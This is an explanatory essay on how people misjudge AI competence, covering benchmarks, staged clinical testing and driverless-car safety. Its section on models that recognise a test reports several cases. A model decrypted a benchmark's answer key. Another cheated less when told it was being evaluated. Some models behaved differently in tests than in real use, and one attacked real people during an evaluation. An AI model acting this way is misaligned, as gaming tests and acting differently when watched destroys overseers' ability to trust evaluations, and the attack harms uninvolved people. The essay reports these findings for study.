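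How hard a question is for humans predicted the models' accuracy fairly well, since almost every model did worse on harder questions. But models also failed on easy questions, and no LLaMA model got even 60% right at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, so a user who saw it solve harder problems than before would have been wrong to assume it had stopped failing at simple ones.

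Larger and more heavily trained models were also less likely to avoid a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer, and human checkers often missed errors on the difficult questions. The title's "less reliable" refers to this unpredictability. The newer models gave more correct answers overall and were less affected by rewording. Models have improved greatly since, so the percentages are out of date, but more recent tests by Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording a request still disrupts some agents' performance.

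The way a model presents its answers can also increase people's confidence in them. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

### A 2026 test of projection

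If people judge machines by human standards, a mistake on an easy task should put them off more than a mistake on a hard one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. The failures came on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

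Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. Under the bidding procedure, their best strategy was to bid what they thought the chance was worth. Someone who expected the tool to succeed 90% of the time, and who didn't mind risk, would bid 0.9 × $0.50 = $0.45.

| Failures in ten attempts | Bid if the same success rate continued | Average bid |
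|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

Participants bid less when they had seen more failures, but it made no clear difference whether the failures were on easy or hard tasks. The average bid was $0.23 after failures on easy tasks and $0.25 after failures on hard tasks, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had predicted a larger gap. A questionnaire on how useful participants expected AI to be did show a small effect in the predicted direction.

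The bids were also cautious. People who had watched the tool succeed nine times out of ten bid as though it would succeed about half the time, so they didn't treat its record as proof that it would work for them. Dislike of risk may explain part of this caution. Participants also had to write the instructions themselves, so they may have doubted their own skill.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that a tool's limits can be clear to users even if they are nothing like a person's. People know a calculator can't hold a conversation, and they still trust its arithmetic. In the experiment, participants could easily see where the failures were because the diagrams ran in order of difficulty. Someone who uses a chatbot for many unrelated tasks doesn't see its failures laid out this way.

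### Why machine abilities cluster differently

In the best-known experiment on uneven ability, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 product-development tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better results than those without it. Another task was to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. On this task, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes such a task as being on the wrong side of the technological frontier.

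Both kinds of task are ordinary work for a consultant, so a manager would expect someone who is good at one to be at least adequate at the other. The result shows that professionals can fail to notice when they have given the model a task it is bad at. It doesn't show how often such tasks come up, since the researchers picked the investment task because GPT-4 was bad at it. Newer models would probably get that task right, but they would have their own weak points, which someone would have to discover.

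Exams for people depend on abilities being correlated. An examiner can't ask everything about a subject, so exams contain questions that only someone who understands the subject is likely to get right. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) examine when such questions can test a machine's understanding.

They describe a person's or a model's grasp of a concept as a rule, f, that marks every possible example or definition as right or wrong, and they call the correct rule f\*. People's wrong rules are few and systematic. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get the middle line of every haiku wrong, and one or two questions will expose the mistake. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that exposes every mistaken rule a person is likely to have. A person whose answers match f\*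 on the keystone will also match it on every other question about the concept.

An exam written for people is a valid test of a model's understanding if the model misunderstands things only in the ways that people do. But a model might have a mistaken rule that no person would have. It could then answer every keystone question correctly and still misapply the concept elsewhere, which Mancoridis and colleagues call Potemkin understanding.

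To look for such cases, the researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They misclassified about 27% of examples (reported in the paper as 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1). When they had to write an example or edit one to fit, they failed 40% of the time. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

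For example, a model that can recite an insurance policy's definition of flood damage might still classify a burst pipe as a flood. An exam that asked only for the definition would not reveal this error.

The argument is weakest in its comparison with people. The paper assumes that someone who can define a concept can use it, and supports this with examples of mistakes that no informed person would make. It doesn't report how people did on the same tasks. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy but fail to spot it in a stranger's account of a quarrel. Some of the classification questions required similar judgments about Reddit posts that behavioural scientists had labelled. If people also got a quarter of those questions wrong, the models' errors would be ordinary.

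The rhyme example is harder to explain away because the model contradicted itself. When Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to judge examples they had just written, GPT-4o's judgments conflicted with its own examples in about 32% of cases. The rate was much lower for two models trained to reason step by step, about 1.5% for o3-mini and about 2% for DeepSeek-R1, so this kind of incoherence may already have become rarer. But DeepSeek-R1 still failed 52% of the editing tasks despite its consistency.

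### "LLMs cannot reason at all"

Brooks's 2017 essay also makes claims about what machines can do, and these have held up less well than his claim about observers. The essay was right about the labelling programs of its day, but any current chatbot that accepts pictures can caption the Frisbee photo and answer all the questions the essay used to show what those programs could not do.

In the 2024 post with the three laws, Brooks wrote that "LLMs cannot reason at all". He added that calling what they do another kind of reasoning leads to "gross failures in predicting" how well the technology will work. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he wrote that a language model responds to a question with something that sounds like an answer rather than an actual answer. ChatGPT had once given him detailed instructions for programming Apple's new chips, with plausible names for functions that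 didn't exist. In the same post, he said specialised coding assistants had made real progress.

In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

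A proof that only sounded right would have failed that check. The model also can't have recalled the answer from its training data, because nobody had found one. It might still have assembled the proof from known techniques, as human mathematicians often do. But in October, OpenAI's AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computing. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

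Brooks could reply that he meant the process, since he wrote that the models "are not doing what humans are doing" when they reason, and a proof doesn't show how the model found it. But he rejected the word because he thought it leads to bad predictions, and his own claim has done badly by that standard. Someone who believed in 2024 that language models couldn't reason at all would hardly have predicted that one would help prove the Riemann hypothesis two years later.

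The psychological claim doesn't depend on any of this, and it applies to the proofs. We would expect a person who had proved the Riemann hypothesis to manage routine office research. In the same month, Hong found that none of six leading models, including Claude Fable 5.2, met the standard for Epoch AI's employees. An observer who inferred general competence from the year's mathematics would have overestimated how well these models do other work, as Brooks's law predicts.

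### When a failure misleads

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is how that ability shows on a particular occasion. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction in both directions. A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's beliefs because the wording confused her. Similarly, a model may fail because of the prompt's format or a limit on the length of its answer.

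Comparisons can also put the machine at a disadvantage, because people often get instructions and practice trials while the model gets a single question. The primatologist Frans de Waal used "anthropodenial" to mean a refusal to see humanlike abilities in animals. Some researchers now warn of a similar bias against machines, which leads people to dismiss an ability because it doesn't work the way it does in humans.

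*A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* reports that the result of a comparison between people and language models depended on the test conditions. An earlier study had found that people understood a set of tricky statements reasonably well and language models didn't. The new experiment reproduced this result only when people could look back at the statements while answering. When the question came straight after the statements, which made rereading harder, people's accuracy fell below that of a range of models. Two newer reasoning models made no mistakes. The older Llama 2 also got everything right when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers instead of reading what it wrote.

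Failures may affect opinions more than successes do. In Vafa and colleagues' data, people were more likely to change their minds about a model after a wrong answer (a predicted 46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). Dreyfuss and Raux found something similar outside the laboratory, with a chatbot that gave parenting advice. Some of its unhelpful answers resembled what a person might have said and others didn't. Both kinds were equally uninformative about its quality, but people trusted the chatbot much less after the less humanlike ones and were less willing to use it again.

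This fits an older finding called algorithm aversion. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes 2015 experiments in which people avoided a forecasting program after watching it work, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. People may also give a machine less credit for its successes. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical series of right and wrong predictions, described as coming from an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised expectations most when people thought a human had made the predictions.

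Observers therefore judge a machine only partly as they would a person. They assume that tasks hard for people are also hard for the machine, but they may forgive its mistakes less and give it less credit. Whether they overestimate or underestimate its competence depends on the task and on what they saw first. Brooks is right that one performance is a poor basis for judging general competence, but the experiments are too mixed to support his claim that such estimates are usually far too high.

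The two errors also differ in how likely someone is to discover them. If the insurer's managers hand over liability claims to the model too early, some of its mistakes will lead to complaints and lawsuits. If they see the model get a sum wrong and decide never to try it on liability claims, they will have no results that could show that decision was wrong.

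## Testing a system in the setting where it will be used

The insurer's managers could settle their argument about liability claims by trying the model on some of those claims. Most of the debate about how to run such tests of AI comes from medicine, because hospitals face the same decision with higher stakes and have long tested treatments on patients before adopting them.

### Benchmarks as a shortlist

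According to *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a position paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, benchmarks are useful for developing methods and finding promising models, but they shouldn't justify deployment. The paper recommends basing that decision on prospective studies, which follow new patients while a system is in use. It also calls for policy changes that would reward this kind of evaluation.

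It notes that many health AI systems were accurate on past patients' records but failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark scores brought clinical benefits.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* describes a failure of this sort. Epic, a medical-records company, sold hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model, which was not a language model, had done well in internal validation, but it missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of patients. If 7 in 100 patients had sepsis, staff would have had to investigate about eight alerts for each case it caught. The Chinese chatbot PreA is closer to the modest systems that helped, because it shortened consultations even though it ran on a small model.

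Benchmarks could be informative despite such cases. Suppose that 20 of 50 high-scoring systems help patients, but only 5 of 50 low-scoring systems do. There would be 30 high-scoring failures and 5 low-scoring successes to write about, even though the high scorers were four times as likely to help. But a hospital that bought a system because of its high score would still have a 60% chance of getting one that didn't help patients, so the paper's proposal is justified even if benchmarks are more informative than it suggests.

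*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) attributes the gap between benchmark scores and real-world performance to unstated assumptions rather than bad benchmark design. One such assumption might be that users ask clear questions in a single message, which a benchmark's makers could fix by adding messier conversations. But no benchmark, however good, can establish that what it measures corresponds to patient outcomes.

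### Past patients and silent running

Suppose a hospital has shortlisted a language model that reads emergency-department notes and warns staff of possible sepsis. It could test the model in five stages:

| Stage | Patients | What happens to the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Local test | Past | Evaluators compare them with the diagnoses |
| Silent running | Current | The system stores them, and staff don't see them |
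| Supervised pilot | Current, a few | Staff check each one before acting |
| Controlled trial | Current, divided at random | Staff get them for one group only |
| Gradual widening | Current, more and more | Staff use them, and the hospital monitors the results |

The local test takes days and puts nobody at risk. It also tests the model on the hospital's own mix of patients instead of the benchmark's. But the tasks have to resemble the work the model will do. A model can answer some questions about medical images from the text alone, and *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) warns that a good score on those questions overstates its readiness to diagnose from images. A model may also do well on a fixed set of questions but much worse when it has to use tools, keep track of long records or hold a conversation, according to *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026).

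The number of sepsis cases limits how precisely the local test can measure the model's catch rate. If 500 records include 35 cases and the model catches 30, the measured rate is 86%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 94%.

Past records also contain traces of what doctors already suspected. If a doctor ordered a blood culture because a patient looked septic, the model can predict sepsis from the order. It would score well on past records but be no use for a patient whose sepsis nobody has suspected yet. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) advises hospitals to specify how they will use a model, examine how its inputs and the recorded outcomes came about, and validate it under the conditions of that use. In the sepsis example, that means testing the model only on notes written before anyone suspected sepsis.

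Grading can also be a problem because doctors disagree. Participants in the discussions behind *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025) asked how to evaluate a decision-support tool when human annotators don't agree. A hospital can measure this disagreement by having two doctors label the same records. If they agree on only 85% of them, a model that matches one doctor 87% of the time isn't clearly better than one that matches that doctor 84% of the time.

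In silent running, the model reads current patients' notes as they arrive, late, unfinished and full of abbreviations. The hospital can then compare when the model gave each warning with when doctors acted. Suppose the model flags 80% of sepsis patients, but doctors had started treating three quarters of those before the warning. The warnings could then have helped at most 20% of sepsis patients.

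The hospital still won't know whether doctors would have acted on the warnings. Silent running also works less well for agents than for a model that gives a single verdict. If an agent's next step is to ask the patient a question, it can't do that silently, so the hospital can't test what the agent would have done with the answer.

### From a supervised pilot to a trial

In a pilot, a few staff see the warnings and decide how to respond. The hospital can then measure how often they accept correct warnings and how often they catch wrong ones, which it could only guess at before.

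*KnowBench* (2026) attempts to measure a system's performance in live use. Knowtex, whose system drafts clinical notes, compares each draft with the version the clinician signs and calculates how much work the draft saved. Over more than a million signed encounters in 13 specialties, the system's "effort reduction" score was 97.99%, with little difference between specialties.

The score comes from real notes signed by the clinicians responsible for them, so it is much better evidence of usefulness than an exam result. But a clinician who signs a note without reading it makes no edits, so an unread draft scores the same as a perfect one. Knowtex also uses the same measurement to train the system, which may learn to write notes that clinicians don't edit, including some with errors that are hard to spot. The company has a standing audit programme, and a hospital could run its own by having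 a second clinician check a random sample of signed notes.

A pilot has no comparison group, so if fewer patients die of sepsis during it, the reason may be the model, a mild winter, or staff being more attentive to sepsis because they are in a pilot.

A controlled trial randomly assigns patients to care with or without the model so that their outcomes can be compared. In the Kenyan trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, an expert panel judged that the model improved the clinical officers' work. In a pilot, that finding alone might have led people to call the model a success. But after comparing patients treated with and without the model, it was still unclear whether the model had reduced treatment failures.

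With 9,691 patients, the trial was large, but not for an outcome that affected only about 2% of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group, or roughly 21,600 in total, more than twice as many as the Kenyan trial.

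The trial may need far more patients if it randomises whole clinics instead of individual patients. Trials often do this because a doctor who learns something from the warnings will use it on the comparison patients too. Patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results, so each additional patient adds less information. This multiplies the required number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 600 patients per clinic and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 7, and the trial needs 150,000 patients.

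Trials that measure common outcomes need far fewer people. The PreA trial, with about 2,000 patients, could measure a difference in the length of consultations. No trial of these sizes would rule out a fatal error that happens once in 100,000 cases.

### Widening the use

After a successful trial, the hospital can extend the system to one ward at a time and decide in advance what results would make it stop. Each new ward has different patients, and the patients in the old wards change over time. For this reason, *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* suggests requiring routine tests for some deployments.

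Accuracy is harder to monitor after deployment because the model now affects the outcomes. If staff respond to a warning by treating a patient early, the patient may never develop recognisable sepsis, and the warning will look like a false alarm in the records. A model that prevents a lot of sepsis could therefore appear to be getting less accurate. To avoid this, the hospital can compare wards that have the model with wards that are still waiting for it. If it chooses the order of the wards at random, the rollout also serves as a controlled trial.

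Agents are also hard to supervise because staff can't review everything an agent does in a day. Developers often use one leading AI model to check another's actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. A hospital that skipped the earlier stages because it planned to monitor its agent closely would be relying on a method that is becoming less effective.

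### Cost, delay and models that change

Trials are expensive, and a hospital can't run one with 21,600 patients for every piece of software, nor does it need to. A pilot may be enough for a model that drafts letters a doctor reads anyway, and if a roll-out is already planned in steps, randomizing the order in which wards get the software adds little to the cost. The cost of trials is a better reason for hospitals to share them than to skip them. The position paper's policy changes would also matter here, because a developer that pays for a trial currently risks a bad result, while competitors that don't run one avoid that risk.

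Delaying a model that works also harms patients. If it prevents 5 treatment failures per 1,000 patients, a comparison group of 10,800 would suffer 54 failures that the model could have prevented. But if it causes 5 extra failures per 1,000, a hospital network that treats 200,000 patients a year and adopts it without a trial would have 1,000 extra failures a year. Possibly nobody would notice, because a rise from 2.0% to 2.5% is hard to see without a comparison group. The case for waiting is weaker where patients would otherwise get no care.

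The objection that models change too fast is harder to answer. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would double five times during an 18-month trial, a 32-fold increase, and the hospital would end up with a careful evaluation of a model that nobody would still choose.

Some of what a trial finds doesn't depend on the model, though. The Kenyan officers, for example, often didn't fully follow sound advice, and they might well be just as reluctant with a newer model. The hospital can also test a new version without repeating everything, by running it silently beside the old one and having doctors review only the patients for whom the two give different results. If the results differ for 3% of 10,000 patients, doctors have 300 cases to review, which is enough to show which version is more accurate unless the two are very close. This comparison can't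 show whether staff will respond to the new version's warnings as they did to the old one's, especially if the warnings are worded differently, so a large change should go back to the pilot stage.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model shows test awareness when it identifies its situation as an evaluation, correctly or not. Unlike a drug in a trial, the model may then behave differently than it otherwise would, so its results may not carry over to real-world use even if the tasks are realistic and the grading is perfect.

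A model that recognises it is being tested can also get an inflated score on an ordinary benchmark. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. This method would not help with a user's real question, which has no encrypted answer to find.

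*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that test awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months. For instance, the reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a remark that a scenario was probably fictional.

The highest figures so far for test awareness are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Anthropic examined transcripts from its automated behaviour tests using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal state. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier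 models. According to a Chinese news report, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one of AISI's tests before the release.

The two percentages measure different things in different tests. AISI's is the share of runs in which the possibility came up at all, while Anthropic's is the share of transcripts in which it seemed to influence a choice. This difference illustrates why Ulurmak and Kurban caution that claims about test awareness need explicit conditions, denominators and scoring procedures. Neither figure shows how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it got better or worse. Cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing almost nothing on that.

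### Suspecting a test and acting on it

A model can suspect a test and carry on exactly as it would have done otherwise. Let s be the share of test runs in which it suspects a test, and d the share of real tasks in which it does. Let b₁ be its rate of bad behaviour when it suspects a test, and b₀ its rate when it doesn't. If nothing else differs, then

rate in real use − rate in the test = (s − d)(b₀ − b₁)

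The difference is zero if suspicion doesn't affect behaviour (b₀ = b₁), even if the model suspects a test 96% of the time. It is also zero if the model is equally suspicious in real use.

To estimate how a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to change that belief and keep the task the same. The pseudonymous writer peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task built to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same change, the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

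Suppose, for illustration, that both models suspected a test in 96% of test runs and 10% of real tasks, and that suspicion had the same effect as the added line. Fable 5.1 would cheat in about 53% of test runs and 57% of real tasks, so the test would predict its real-world cheating rate well. Fable 5.2 would cheat in 8% of test runs and 31% of real tasks. It would still cheat less often than Fable 5.1 in real tasks, but the gap would be much smaller than in the test. Peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single artificial task.

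Tests can also underestimate how safely models behave in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, compared safety tests with similar situations in real use, in which agents on long tasks ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models studied behaved less safely in the tests.

Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to the results, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did. The correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would obey in real use. This may also explain why the line peralice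 added had such an effect on Fable 5.2, since the line included what the benchmark measured as well as the fact that it was a benchmark.

Models also mistake real situations for tests. In July 2026, during a cyber-security evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no connection to the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. So the belief in its reasoning that the targets were simulated can't fully explain the attacks. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning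 describes the situation as a simulation.

Silent running avoids much of this problem. The sepsis model gets the same notes as in real use, so s and d should be equal and the difference in the formula should be zero, however likely the model is to treat its input as a test. An agent is harder to test this way because blocking its actions, which makes silent running safe, may also reveal the test.

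## Whether rising scores mislead about readiness for autonomous use

Suppose the insurer has tested its model on real claims and decided that a person must still approve every refusal. A few months later, a new model beats the old one on every benchmark. The managers now have to guess whether to prepare for autonomous use next year or in the 2030s. Experts give both answers, mostly because they disagree about which part of the job takes longest.

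### The long tail

Brooks's third law of AI is that, unless people carefully restrict where a system operates, it will meet a long tail of special cases that take decades to find and fix. Brooks describes chess as a closed world with no surprise pieces, so faster computers could handle its special cases through search. Driving takes place in an open world, where a car may meet blizzards, tumbleweeds and flying sheets of styrofoam. People handle these with general knowledge unrelated to driving, but a system without that knowledge needs training for each one.

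Rare cases can add up to a lot of work. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd insurance claim, and each accounts for one claim in 100,000. Together they make up 10% of all claims. An insurer with 200,000 claims a year would see each kind about twice a year on average, and about one kind in seven wouldn't turn up in the first year.

Brooks's argument for putting "boxes" around AI systems assumes that the systems lack general knowledge, which is less true of language models than of the cars he had in mind. A model that can apply a policy's wording to an unfamiliar claim doesn't need training on all 10,000 kinds of claim. How much this shortens the tail of rare cases depends on how well models reason about new cases, which Brooks has underestimated.

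His third law of robotics, from *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, puts numbers on the delay. A robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time, and each further "nine" (99.99%, then 99.999%) takes another ten. At best, then, the failure rate t years after the demonstration, for t of 10 or more, is

failure rate = 10^−(2 + t/10)

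which halves about every three years.

Brooks bases this rule of thumb on almost five decades in the field, not on data. He argues that demonstrations hide failures. Graduate students help the robot through its task, which they won't do for a customer, and a video doesn't show how many attempts it took or whether someone was operating the robot remotely. He also says that software is easier to make reliable, because it runs on a predictable machine and tends to fail where it interacts with people or the physical world. A model that settles claims doesn't control a robot, but it does have to deal with customers.

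### Fast models and slow organisations

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than capability will. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They don't regard such bottlenecks as permanent, and want researchers to find ways to speed up drug testing.

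In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the public tends to misread claims of rising benchmark scores as meaning that AI agents will soon take everyone's jobs. His position grew out of a 2025 essay he wrote with Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), and that essay counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. He thinks its account of AI's effects will hold unless there is some future discontinuity, perhaps from AI that automates AI research. He takes that possibility seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

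Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably exist at some point in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. If they are right, the gap between benchmark scores and performance in real work will soon close.

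Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. They calculate that AI itself has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They also extrapolate several trends, including the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does, and most of these extrapolations give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

This is better evidence than exam scores because it concerns research that a company actually does. But some of it comes from staff estimates of their own productivity, which Lifland and colleagues say may be too optimistic. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up of this size had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model, and they haven't reached a firm conclusion about why the model did so badly. An AI company can also change its procedures overnight and repeat a failed experiment,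 while an insurer has to answer to regulators and to customers who remember being wrongly refused.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt the forecast, but because most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked results. They see a "growing chasm" between those tests and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models, which would show whether this gap is also closing.

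### How long another nine takes

If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, as it has recently, models would gain another nine of reliability on tasks of a fixed length every 15 to 20 months, compared with 120 months for robots under Brooks's rule. On METR's curve, the odds of failure on a task of length t are (t/h)^β, where h is the 50% horizon, so h has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/β) to make those odds ten times smaller. That takes 4.1 doublings with GPT-5's slope of 0.81, and 5.5 with the flatter slope of 0.6 that OpenAI's internal figures suggested.

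The calculation is probably too optimistic, because it relies on the part of the curve that METR's data support least and on tasks with checkable answers. Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents' reliability improved more slowly than their accuracy. Even so, the pace would have to be six to eight times slower to match Brooks's rule. Nobody has yet measured how often models fail on the same real work over several years, so the true figure could be anywhere in between.

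### The delay in driverless cars

Driverless cars are Brooks's example of an open world, and they have been around long enough to test these views. In 2007, six of them completed a DARPA contest in a mock city. Ten years later, executives were promising that the technology would arrive soon. Brooks keeps a list of 20 of their forecasts. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none had come true by then, even late.

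Cruise, the early leader, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until one dragged a person whom another car had just hit. General Motors, which owned Cruise, suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it a year later. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics as "ultimately validated" after authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets.

That verdict no longer held by the end of 2024, when Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had a service in San Francisco that Brooks admitted looked and felt like an ordinary taxi. Waymo operated in three American cities at the start of 2025 and five at the end. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) puts the number at 14 in September 2026. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed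 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day. Nearly half the miles its cars drove were without a passenger.

### The safety record

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. US federal rules require companies to report crashes involving automation, including many too minor to prompt a call to the police, while the figures for human drivers cover only crashes that the police recorded. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

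| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| – in Phoenix | 76% lower |
| – in Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| – in San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Running into the car in front | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 40% lower |

The city figures come from ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Overall, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 per million miles for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

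Hughes (2026) objects in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues did make subjective judgements, but the difference would disappear only if they had missed more than two thirds of the reportable crashes.

Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The company did this analysis itself, but it covers far more driving, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

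Even this distance is too short to show how the cars compare with human drivers on deaths. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would average between two and three over the same distance. A system no safer than human drivers would have none about 7% of the time.

A good record in Phoenix didn't guarantee an equally good one in San Francisco, which matters to anyone planning to extend a system to new work. Regulators who had seen only the Phoenix results would have expected 76% fewer crashes in San Francisco, where the actual reduction was 35%. Some of the difference may come from how often people in each city report crashes to the police.

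### What the remote staff do

Waymo's cars still rely on three groups of people, according to Brooks in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Agents answer passengers' calls, gig workers close doors that passengers have left open, and remote staff give stuck cars instructions, such as to ignore a dead traffic light, but don't steer them. Companies don't publish how often cars request remote help, but Brooks reports a belief that it is every few miles.

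The number of nines therefore depends on what counts as a failure. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, more than 99.999% of five-mile rides end without a reportable crash. But if a car needs help every four miles on average, and the requests are independent, only 29% of such rides end without help. The cars are safe partly because they request help when uncertain. The insurer could do the same by having its model send doubtful claims to a person, provided the model can identify them.

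This arrangement fails when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but they sometimes needed a person to confirm that it was safe, and the requests piled up until stationary cars blocked the streets. If 1,000 cars each need half a minute of help every 20 minutes, they keep 25 people busy. If a power cut makes each car need that help every two minutes, the company needs 250 people. The insurer would have the same problem after a flood, when its model might send most claims to staff who usually handle only a few.

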